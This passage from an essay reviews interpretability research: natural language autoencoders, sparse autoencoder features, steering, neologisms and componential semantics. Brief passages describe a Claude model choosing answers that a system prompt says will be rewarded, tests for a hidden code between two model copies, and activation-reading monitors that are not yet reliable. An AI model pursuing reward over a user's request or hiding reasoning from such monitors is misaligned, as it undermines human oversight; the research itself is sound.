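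Their experiments with altered directions are more informative, because they show that the system had not simply memorised which label belongs to which direction. When the researchers injected several directions at once, the explanation combined their meanings, and when they reversed a direction, the meaning shifted accordingly.

### Translating an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need anyone's labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the following error small:

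$$\lVert h - \mathrm{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2$$

Anthropic explains in its public introduction to the method that researchers can't check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Instead, they count a description as good if a second copy of Claude can rebuild the activation from it.

The verbalizer could reduce this error without writing readable English. To make its text readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. In the finished NLAs for three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

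Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, the direction "opposite the bakery" will get a visitor to a house even if the bakery has become a bank, provided that the visitor and the person giving directions both remember the bakery. The verbalizer and the reconstructor began as copies of the same model, so they too have a lot in common to rely on.

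Something like this happens. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims that were related to the text, as this one was, hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Deleting true claims hurt it even more, but the differences were too noisy to reliably judge single claims by their effect on reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which tests NLAs by reversing one claim at a time, also describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

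Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make the explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved.

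The same paper shows that the training can also fail to reward useful detail. When a text fits several activations, the reconstructor's best output is their average. A more precise text therefore gets no extra reward if it rules out some of those activations but leaves the average unchanged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a secret code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information isn't hidden in the choice or order of words, but weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding, which could survive translation. In the invented case, a French version of "formal writing" might still lead the second model to contracts.

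Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But he says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

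### Human readers and unrelated models

In the invented case, asking a person to apply the label would have exposed the mistake. Researchers more often use people to check their judge models. People agreed with Li, Guo and colleagues' judge 81% of the time. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 explanations for signs that the model suspected a test, and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%. These figures suggest that judge models read English much as people do, but they don't measure whether the explanations describe the activations correctly.

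Explainers from unrelated model families would share fewer tendencies, but they read another family's activations poorly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested trained verbalizers that answered questions from Llama's activations alone. A Llama verbalizer named the right sport for 84% of athletes and the right currency for 79% of countries, while a Ministral verbalizer managed 20% and 0%. Qwen did much better at explaining Llama's features, but it was trained on the same Neuronpedia labels as the other explainers, so its answers were not independent.

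The reader is easier to keep separate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* has an independent model make predictions from an explanation, and then from an explanation of some other activation. If the predictions are equally good, the explanation contained nothing specific to its own activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, recover the source text from an activation and evaluate the result with a separate question-answering model that they don't train further. Their method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative. But this measures how well the text describes the input, which isn't enough to show how the model processed it.

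### Predictions about interventions

Interventions need no judge of meaning, because they test a label against the target model's own output. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers suspected that a feature for Texas was active along the way. When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would have been unlikely if the features had meant something else. The test is not perfectly direct, because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude.

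NLAs allow a similar test. The explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, too, planned to use "rabbit" to rhyme with the line of verse ending in "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanations, changed related words as well, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

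Adding "mouse" to the text might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, so the team tried an edit that didn't name the expected answer. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

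Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added numbers may act like an extra sentence in the prompt, and that the affected state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Their reading is safer, because adding the idea of a penalty might have worked even if the original explanation had been wrong. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for that explanation than it is against a private code, since it does show that the reconstructor turns "penalized" into something that affects Claude in the expected way.

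Some predictions can be checked without using the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model was treating the users as native Russian speakers. The team suspected faulty training examples and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. Anyone with access to the data could confirm this.

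### Planted facts

Researchers can also put something into a model and test whether an explainer finds it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues needed such a test because verbalizers often seemed to answer from their own knowledge. On questions like the one about currencies, their trained verbalizer averaged 64% with Llama's activations, the same as an ordinary Llama given only the original text. The verbalizer could have extracted "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" itself.

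So they invented people with countries of origin, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes matched what one might guess from the names, the verbalizer named the right country for 72% of the people. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, it scored zero on all six kinds of question, although the target had learned the facts.

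They then taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful translation could not have contained the answers, but the verbalizer gave the right favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the verbalizer clearly gave answers that had no basis in the target.

These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and methods older than NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results with a model trained to be misaligned. AI agents that could read NLA explanations found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. An agent can follow up a false lead and drop it, though, so the explanations could be useful in an investigation even if many of them were wrong.

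## Can a feature's meaning be stated without using language?

In one sense, every feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already has a description without words: its encoder weights, its offsets and its direction $d_i$. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, each direction is a list of 512 numbers, and nobody could tell from those numbers that a feature responds to Arabic.

Specifying a feature is therefore different from understanding it. A specification determines how active the feature is on any text. Someone who understands the feature can say roughly which new texts would activate it, and what the model would then do, without running the network. The 512 numbers help only with specifying the feature, and a good label gives some understanding but only a loose specification. Goodenough's rule for Moalan uncles provided both specification and understanding, because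 kinship has a notation that doesn't depend on the words he was explaining. Some model features have a similar notation, but most probably don't.

### Programs that recognise DNA and Arabic

For a few features, Bricken and colleagues wrote short programs that recognise the kind of text the feature seemed to respond to. They call these programs proxies. The proxy for DNA sequences gives a string *s* the score

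$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{DNA})}{P(s)}$$

The top line is the probability of getting *s* by picking letters at random from A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4. Any other character has a probability of almost zero (10⁻¹⁰). The bottom line is the probability of *s* in ordinary training text, which the program estimates by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in *s*.

Suppose TGGAGT consists of two tokens, each of which makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training text. Then the numerator is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024, and the denominator is 10⁻¹⁰. The ratio is about 2.4 million and its natural logarithm is 14.7, so the program classifies the string as DNA. If we put a space in the middle and leave the token frequencies unchanged, the score drops to −8.3 and the program rejects the string.

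The proxy for Arabic script relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Arabic characters occupy certain ranges of numbers, so a program can recognise them without knowing any Arabic. By Bayes' rule, the ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

If every character of *s* is in the Arabic ranges, the numerator on the right is 1. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the denominator is 0.0013 and the ratio is about 770.

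Although Arabic is rare in the training text, it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activity is above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. The correlation is imperfect partly because other features also respond to Arabic. For example, in a random sample, the main feature was inactive on five cases of the prefix *al-* ("the"), and a second Arabic feature was active on exactly those five.

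The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. These figures partly measure the quality of the proxy programs. The base64 proxy also accepts hexadecimal numbers, for which the SAE has a separate feature. The DNA proxy rejects sequences with spaces in them, while the feature stays active. The feature is also active on the characters 5'-, which biologists write just before a sequence to mark one end of a strand. When the team switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed.

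Someone with only the program would have counted these cases as mistakes by the feature. Bricken and colleagues could see that the program was wrong because they knew how people write DNA sequences. So the program, like a label, is a hypothesis about the feature, and in this case it was slightly worse than the word "DNA". Its advantage is that anyone who runs it gets the same answer, without relying on a scorer that might share the explainer's habits.

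### Reading a feature from the weights

A program has to start with someone's guess about the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) avoids the guess by working from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without any passages or an explainer.

A language model starts with a list of numbers for each token that it reads, called the token's embedding. It has a second list for each token that it might produce. Some models, such as Gemma 2, use the same lists for both purposes, and others, such as Llama 3.1 8B, don't. For feature *i* and token *t*, Liu and Deng compute

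$$\text{input score} = w_i \cdot e_t \qquad\qquad \text{output score} = N(d_i) \cdot u_t$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder weights, $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $u_t$ is its output list and $N$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature. A high output score means that the feature tends to make the token more likely to come next.

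They then ask whether the ten highest-scoring tokens belong together. To pass, a feature's ten tokens must be spelled similarly and have similar embeddings, and a few tokens must dominate the scores. One feature that passed has *freezer*, *refrigeration*, *ice* and *chilled* among its top tokens, and another has words for "your" in several languages.

About 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed on output scores, with more passing in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. The input scores showed the reverse, with many coherent features early on and hardly any after the first third of the network. So early features in Llama mostly respond to tokens, and late ones mostly predict them. A method that used only one of the two scores would miss this difference.

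The predictions also held when the model was running. Liu and Deng switched off 100 features per layer that had passed the tests and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88–100% of comparisons, the change was larger than for a matched feature that had failed.

The 24% and 26% depend on the cutoffs, so they are not counts of features that have a meaning. Liu and Deng inspected features by hand and then set each cutoff at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, so half the features in that layer pass each test by construction. Moving the cutoffs hardly changed the pattern across layers. The spelling test is also biased against features for topics whose words look nothing alike, such as *dog*, *wolf* and *fox*.

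Some features have functions that have little to do with particular words. A language model uses attention to pass information from one token's position to another's, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. Liu and Deng computed from the weights which features should strongly affect what a head in the next layer attends to. They then removed features that seemed to direct a head towards a few targets. This typically affected the head at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature did.

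A label based on passages would leave this out. The weights specify it precisely, but mostly in terms of other features. For example, where feature 12 is active, the head attends to places where feature 90 is active, which we can't understand without knowing what feature 90 is. The table with [±ZOG] and [±PLIM] had a similar problem, since it showed how words are related but not what they apply to. Unlike in that table, some of the features here can be traced to tokens, but a reader still has to understand those tokens as words. We can compute without English that *freezer*, *ice* and *chilled* have the highest scores, but we need English to see that the feature has to do with cold.

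### Raising a feature and removing it

We can also describe a feature by its effects. When Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fitted the label. Removing the feature while the model processed a passage in Arabic made it worse at predicting the Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop.

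This is good evidence because the SAE's training never used the model's output, so an effect on the output that fits the label is unlikely to be a by-product of the training. Changing a feature's activity to change what a model writes is called steering.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) turned such effects into labels. One of its methods uses output scores much like Liu and Deng's. The other raises the feature's activation while the model processes 32 random snippets of text, and records which tokens become more or less likely. For both methods, an explainer then reads the list of tokens and writes a label, so language is used to describe the effect but not to measure it.

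They compared these labels with ordinary ones based on passages in two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. A label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of text, one produced while the team raised the feature and one for each of two random features. It had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

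The ordinary labels usually did better on the input test and the output-based labels on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

One feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, but increasing its activation makes the model write about war. An explainer given only the passages will mention business, and one given only the output will mention war. Together, the passages and the output suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*.

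Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B:

| How the descriptions compare | Share |
|---|---|
| similar | 41% |
| different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| the output description is a more general version | 23% |
| no clear relation | 13% |

They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the differences. So for more than a third of the features, the question "what does this feature mean?" has two answers. Bricken and colleagues wanted the two answers to agree. That is reasonable if the answers only have to make sense together, but the business feature would fail if both had to mention the same topic.

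Steering has limits as evidence of meaning. Steering that is too weak has no visible effect, and steering that is too strong ruins the text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the strength by how much it changed the model's predictions. But they fixed the feature at a high value on every token, which may never happen in normal use, so the result may include effects the feature doesn't usually have. They also concede that methods tied to the model's vocabulary may fail for features that words don't naturally express, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

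### Lists of passages

Perhaps we could show the passages that activate a feature and leave out the label. Logicians call this an extensional definition, because it lists the things a term covers instead of giving a condition they must meet. Goodenough started from such a list for *uncle*. The passages contain language, but they don't describe the feature. Someone who can't read Arabic, for instance, could learn to recognise the script from twenty examples.

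A list doesn't settle new cases. Suppose the passages that activate a feature mention Paris, Rome and Madrid. The feature might respond to capitals, which include Tokyo but not Milan, or to large European cities, which include Milan but not Tokyo. Both rules fit the list. We can run the network on a passage about Milan, just as Goodenough could ask a speaker about a relative who wasn't on his list. But that only adds one more item, and we would still have to choose a general rule.

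The list also depends on which text researchers searched. They call a feature dead if they find no examples of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2-2B and wrote or assembled 1,600 prompts for each, using the words that the feature seemed to promote or suppress. Of the features from the running total that all layers add to, 62% activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9% of those from the feed-forward parts. A single token was enough for most of the features that activated.

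This shows that an empty list of examples is poor evidence that nothing activates a feature. But any activity counted as a success, so the features may not respond mainly to what those words suggest.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the problem is the words we already have. They assume that machines and people divide up the world differently, so a familiar word will suggest a closer match between their concepts than there is. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call its concept something like sentiment-M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

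They also propose neologisms that the model itself can use. They add one new token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, leaving the rest of the model fixed. The training uses prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", each paired with one response that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In one experiment, Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. A new word for diversity made its guesses much more varied. In another experiment, a new word was trained on the answers that Gemma had rated best and worst. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when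 asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

A later paper asked models what their new words mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, on a small Gemma model. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's own explanation of it, and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

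| What the prompt contains | Average distance covered |
|---|---|
| the new word | 92% |
| a long description, summarised from the model's answers to twelve questions | 83% |
| the first synonym the model gave | 25% |
| the best synonym it gave | 39% |

*Lack* was one of the synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 43 sentences to 16 on average. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It is a real counterpart to the invented case where two models used "formal writing" for contracts. *Lack* would pass a test that only measured whether it works on the models, but it would mislead a person who read it as an explanation.

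One objection to neologisms is that a new word still has to be learned through old ones. This is true for the model, since the new token appears in English prompts, its training examples are English answers, and its embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's. *Concept Tokens* (2026) relies even more on existing words, because it trains a new token on a collection of ordinary definitions of a word, with the token replacing that word.

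An SAE feature already has a new name of sorts. Bricken and colleagues, for example, call the Arabic one A/1/3450. That name avoids misleading associations, but as with [±ZOG], readers can't tell what it means without examples or a description.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept most of this. They allow that any concept may be describable at length in existing words, but reply that such a description would be too clumsy to use. Without the word *house*, for instance, we couldn't easily form *houseboat* or *courthouse*. They also distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. This is a good argument for new words as a convenience, but it doesn't show that meaning is independent of language.

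Most of the experiments don't test the more ambitious idea either, because the concepts already had English names. The researchers produced the training answers by asking a model for short or flattering ones. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared a new word for short answers with a plain instruction. The new word covered 95.5% of the distance and the instruction covered 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction covered 86% and the new word 69%.

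In a harder case, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, gives a higher probability than to a reference answer. No ordinary word means this. With the new word, 67% of the answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that models trained to give reckless advice on sports or finance in response to a new token hardly ever did so for any of 21 ordinary prompts. These results suggest that a new word can specify something for a model that people can't easily put into English, but not that anyone understands it better as a result.

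### How far an outside notation reaches

Features for DNA and Arabic can be specified without a verbal description because biologists and the designers of Unicode had already created suitable notations. Computer code, dates and chess positions also have notations, so programs could probably specify some features for those. Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked their examples because they were easy, and that a proxy for something like text about fantasy games would be hard to define. Nobody seems to have counted how many features have a suitable notation.

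A partly formal language gives a rough idea of the limits of such notations. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features and designed a notation with three main elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only that word. A *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches anything in a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". Descriptions can also combine these elements or restrict them to a context, such as politics.

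Labels in this notation were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more repeatable. Given different samples of passages for the same feature, the explainer wrote identical descriptions 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two methods that used plain English.

Only the notation's symbols are fully independent of language. A program could match lexemes using a list of word forms, but the field "color" is an English word in brackets, much like Katz's (Colour). Boggust and colleagues found that fields become more common and lexemes less common in later layers. A notation that doesn't use language is therefore likely to cover fewer features in deeper layers.

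The features that are easiest to specify may be the least interesting. An exact string fully specifies a feature that is active on a single word, but Heap and colleagues showed that an SAE can find such features even in a network with random weights.

Boggust and colleagues also measured understanding directly. They asked 24 people who work with AI to read descriptions of twelve features and, for each feature, write three phrases that would activate it and one similar phrase that wouldn't. For nine of the features, people did at least as well with the structured notation as with plain English. One plain-English label included the explanation that "expected to" often indicates a prediction about the future, which misled a participant into thinking that the phrase wouldn't activate the feature in a sentence about what the phrase means.

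For another feature, the structured description was the field "days of the week". This was accurate, but many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because the feature responds to days within full sentences. The plain label, "days of the week indicating specific events", was vaguer about the rule, but it led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

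## Are the features of a model the parts that word meanings are made of?

Two of the listed shortcomings concern the idea that word meanings have parts. Semantic features describe only some of the vocabulary, and they lack clear definitions. For example, a chair on a metal runner may or may not be [+WITH LEGS]. An SAE can write the activation for any token as a sum of features, whether the word is *uncle*, *red* or *the*. But those features need not be parts of the word's meaning, and most of the evidence suggests that they aren't, so an SAE may not avoid the first problem.

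### How far can we divide *bachelor*?

In *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, Katz and Fodor (1963) hoped to break meanings down into "atomic concepts". They described each sense of a word with two kinds of element. Markers, such as (Human) and (Male), occur in the descriptions of many words. A distinguisher, written as a phrase in square brackets, covers the rest of the sense's meaning. For the seal sense of *bachelor*, the distinguisher includes fur and the lack of a mate.

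Katz and Fodor moved (Young) out of the distinguisher and made it a marker, because *the old bachelor finally died* can't be about the young seal or the young knight. Bolinger (1965), in *The atomization of meaning*, did the same with the rest of the distinguisher. *Phocine* means "of seals", so *the phocine bachelor* has to be a seal, and (Phocine) becomes a marker. *The hairless bachelor* can't be a fur seal, so (Hirsute) becomes one too. Katz and Fodor had no principled place to stop, and if we keep going, the distinguisher ends up empty and we have markers that are useful for hardly any other word.

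The markers also need an order. (Inferior) can apply both to a low grade of nobility and to a low academic degree, but only if another marker above it shows which kind of rank is meant. Otherwise each use needs its own marker. Bolinger also complained that nobody could tell from a handful of cases whether the theory would work beyond the sets of words the examples came from. This is the objection about partial coverage.

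### *Red* minus colour

Pitt traces the widespread scepticism about definitions in cognitive science to a 1980 paper by Fodor, who by then opposed them, and three colleagues. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) lists the main arguments from Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*. One is Quine's circle. Another is that linguists have found few good definitions beyond those of *bachelor* and *vixen*. A third is that there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then combine them.

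The fourth is known as the residuum problem. If we take "unmarried" away from *bachelor*, we are left with "man", which is a meaning in its own right. *Red* plausibly contains "coloured", since whatever is red is coloured. But whatever is left when we take "coloured" away has to separate red from blue and green, and it is hard to see how it could do that without applying only to coloured things. If it applies only to coloured things, "coloured" was redundant. Fodor thought the remainder wasn't a possible meaning.

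This is a good argument against analysing *red* as a list of independent conditions, and Pitt concedes much the same about *blue*. It is weaker against *stallion*, because "male", "adult" and "horse" are independent conditions. So the argument limits how many words componential analysis can cover, but it doesn't show that no word has parts.

Fodor instead proposed atomism, the view that most word meanings have no parts. This makes it harder to explain how people acquire them. In their review of the book, Stainton and Viger (2000) describe the "doorknob" problem of why people get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs and not, say, from kosher dill pickles. Someone who already had the parts of the concept could put them together after seeing a few doorknobs, but a concept without parts needs some other explanation.

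### Cups, bowls and penguins

Other critics accepted that words have something like features but denied that the features have sharp boundaries. In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments in which people named drawings of containers. As the containers became wider, fewer people called them cups and more called them bowls, but people did not all switch at the same width. When people imagined food in the container, they switched to *bowl* at a smaller width. A feature such as [±WIDE] would therefore need a cut-off that varies between speakers and depends on what is in the container.

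Around the same time, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin over a penguin as an example of a bird. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also asked people to list the attributes of things such as vehicles and pieces of furniture. Few attributes applied to every member of a category, and the members people considered most typical shared the most attributes with the others.

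Labov's results are stronger evidence against definitions than typicality ratings are. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although *odd number* has an exact definition. Typicality ratings therefore don't show that a word lacks a definition. Labov's participants disagreed about which word applied, which is harder to reconcile with a shared definition.

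A model feature can handle gradual change, because its activity is a number. Grindrod sees this as a possible advantage over older theories, which treated each part as either present or absent. But he also points out that it is unclear what it would mean to halve the strength of a "royal" part in *king*.

The question about the chair on a runner also takes a different form. The network gives the feature a definite activity for any passage about the chair, so any vagueness is in the feature's label. If the label is "furniture with legs", we may be unable to decide whether it fits.

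### Printed words in strips

Features began to look like parts of meanings well before SAEs. In 2013, researchers took the list of numbers that a small language model had learned for *king*, subtracted the list for *man* and added the list for *woman*. The result was close to the list for *queen*. The same difference separated *uncle* from *aunt*. This arithmetic reproduces the proportions used in componential analysis, such as *man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*.

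SAEs seem to extend this from a few directions to millions. Grindrod calls the resulting theory the feature composition view. On this view, *king* might consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In the sentence *Edith got a toy lion for her birthday*, the model might remove "ferocious" from *lion* and add "cuddly".

Grindrod argues that this view doesn't follow from the fact that an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, because the activation need not be made of those features. In Grindrod's analogy, we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns will be identical, and we can rebuild many different words by combining them. The words that share a column have something in common, but it has to do with font and layout, not meaning.

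This reply is convincing, and Heap and colleagues' results support it, since features got plausible labels even in random networks, which can't have learned what any word means. But the analogy leaves out that many features, unlike strips of paper, do seem to have a meaning we can recognise, as Grindrod grants. Researchers can also change what a model writes by changing a feature, though this doesn't show that the feature is part of a word's meaning.

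### Four features on *growing*

To see what actual features look like, Grindrod looked up the word *growing* in the fourth sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four features had noticeable activity:

| Label written by a person | Activity, as % of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow"/"grown" | 45 |
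| words predicting *me*, *myself* or *I* | 15 |
| word endings with *-ing* | 12 |
| physical or body-related verbs | 8 |

These features do describe the word's role in the sentence. The first and third together identify the word's form. The second fits a narrator talking about himself. The last seemed wrong to Grindrod until he looked at the passages that activate it most. They contain phrases such as "her nostrils flared", which suggest that the feature is for verbs about parts of the body.

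But the first feature covers nearly all of the meaning of *grow*. None of the features divides that meaning as a linguist might, into "become" and "larger". Grindrod admits he chose the example because it was unusually clean, so it should have helped the composition view.

That example covered only one word in a single-layer model, so he also looked at 25 random features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The topics in their labels include salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries and video compression. He concludes that such features are too specific to be basic building blocks. He adds that the largest SAEs have tens of millions of features, far more than there are words. Componential analysis was appealing because it used a few components to describe many words, and a set of features larger than the vocabulary lacks that advantage.

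I think this is strong evidence against a small stock of basic parts, but specific features could still be parts of the meanings of more specific words. For example, "salt" would be a natural component of *brine*. If the composition view is right, the salt feature should be active on *brine* as well as on *salt*, but we can't test this by looking at labels.

### Why an SAE may learn words instead of components

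SAEs might not find components even when they exist. A short calculation, which appears in neither literature, shows why. Suppose a network represents sex on one axis and age on another, with *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (−1, 1), *boy* at (1, −1) and *girl* at (−1, −1).

The activity of an ordinary SAE feature can't be negative, so a dictionary of components needs one feature for each half of each axis: male (1, 0), female (−1, 0), adult (0, 1) and young (0, −1). *Man* is then male plus adult, each with an activity of 1. A dictionary of whole words also has four features. The direction of the feature for *man* is the unit vector (1, 1)/√2, so rebuilding the word takes an activity of √2.

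| | Components | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Features active on each word | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity on each word | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to total activity, so training favours whole words. No dictionary of any size can have a lower average total activity. Because every direction has a length of one, the total activity on a word is at least the distance from the SAE's offset $b_d$ to the word, and no offset brings the average distance to the four corners below 1.41. A TopK SAE that allows one active feature must also use whole words. If it allows two, training favours neither dictionary.

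Adding horses on a third axis still doesn't give the components the lowest total activity. The eight words then need six components, with a total activity of 3 per word. Another set of six features, made up of "adult male", "adult female", "young male", "young female", "person" and "horse", has a total of 2.41.

When the SAE has room for only two features, its features are the components again. If the offset is at *girl*, one feature for male and another for adult, each with an activity of 0 or 2, rebuild all four words exactly. These are the two columns of the linguist's table. Two features that each stand for a whole word can't rebuild all four. So using few features, as the linguist tries to, and using little activity, as the SAE is trained to, lead to the same analysis only when the dictionary is small.

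Real activations won't form such a neat square, and in other arrangements the combinations take up more room. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one has to be active.

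### Features with holes

The same arithmetic can damage features that an SAE does learn separately. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most tokens that start with S but not on *short*, although the model can spell *short* and a probe classifies it correctly. Another feature, active on forms of *short*, supplies the information instead. It points only slightly in the probe's direction (cosine 0.12), but on this token it is about five times as active as the general feature typically is, so it contributes about as much in that direction as the general feature typically does.

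To confirm this, they switched off the feature for *short*, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. If they removed the probe's direction from the feature beforehand, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

In feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on a word whose more specific feature already includes it. If "starts with S" and "short" point at right angles, two separate features have a total activity of 2 on *short*, while one combined feature has 1.41. An SAE trained to keep total activity low therefore tends to learn the combined feature. The general feature then has to stay inactive on *short*, or the SAE would add "starts with S" twice. The features for "sta" and "state" in the DECODE study look like another case.

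Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the more general feature did not activate when the more specific feature was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

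Feature splitting is less harmful to the composition view than absorption. In splitting, a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as when "starts with L" divides into capital and small letters. We can still identify the pieces and use them together. In absorption, a feature is missing from some of the words it should apply to, but a part of meaning should be present in every word whose meaning includes it. It is as if a linguist marked *man* and *boy* as [+MALE] but left *stallion* blank because the entry for *stallion* already implied it.

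### Is there a right size of dictionary?

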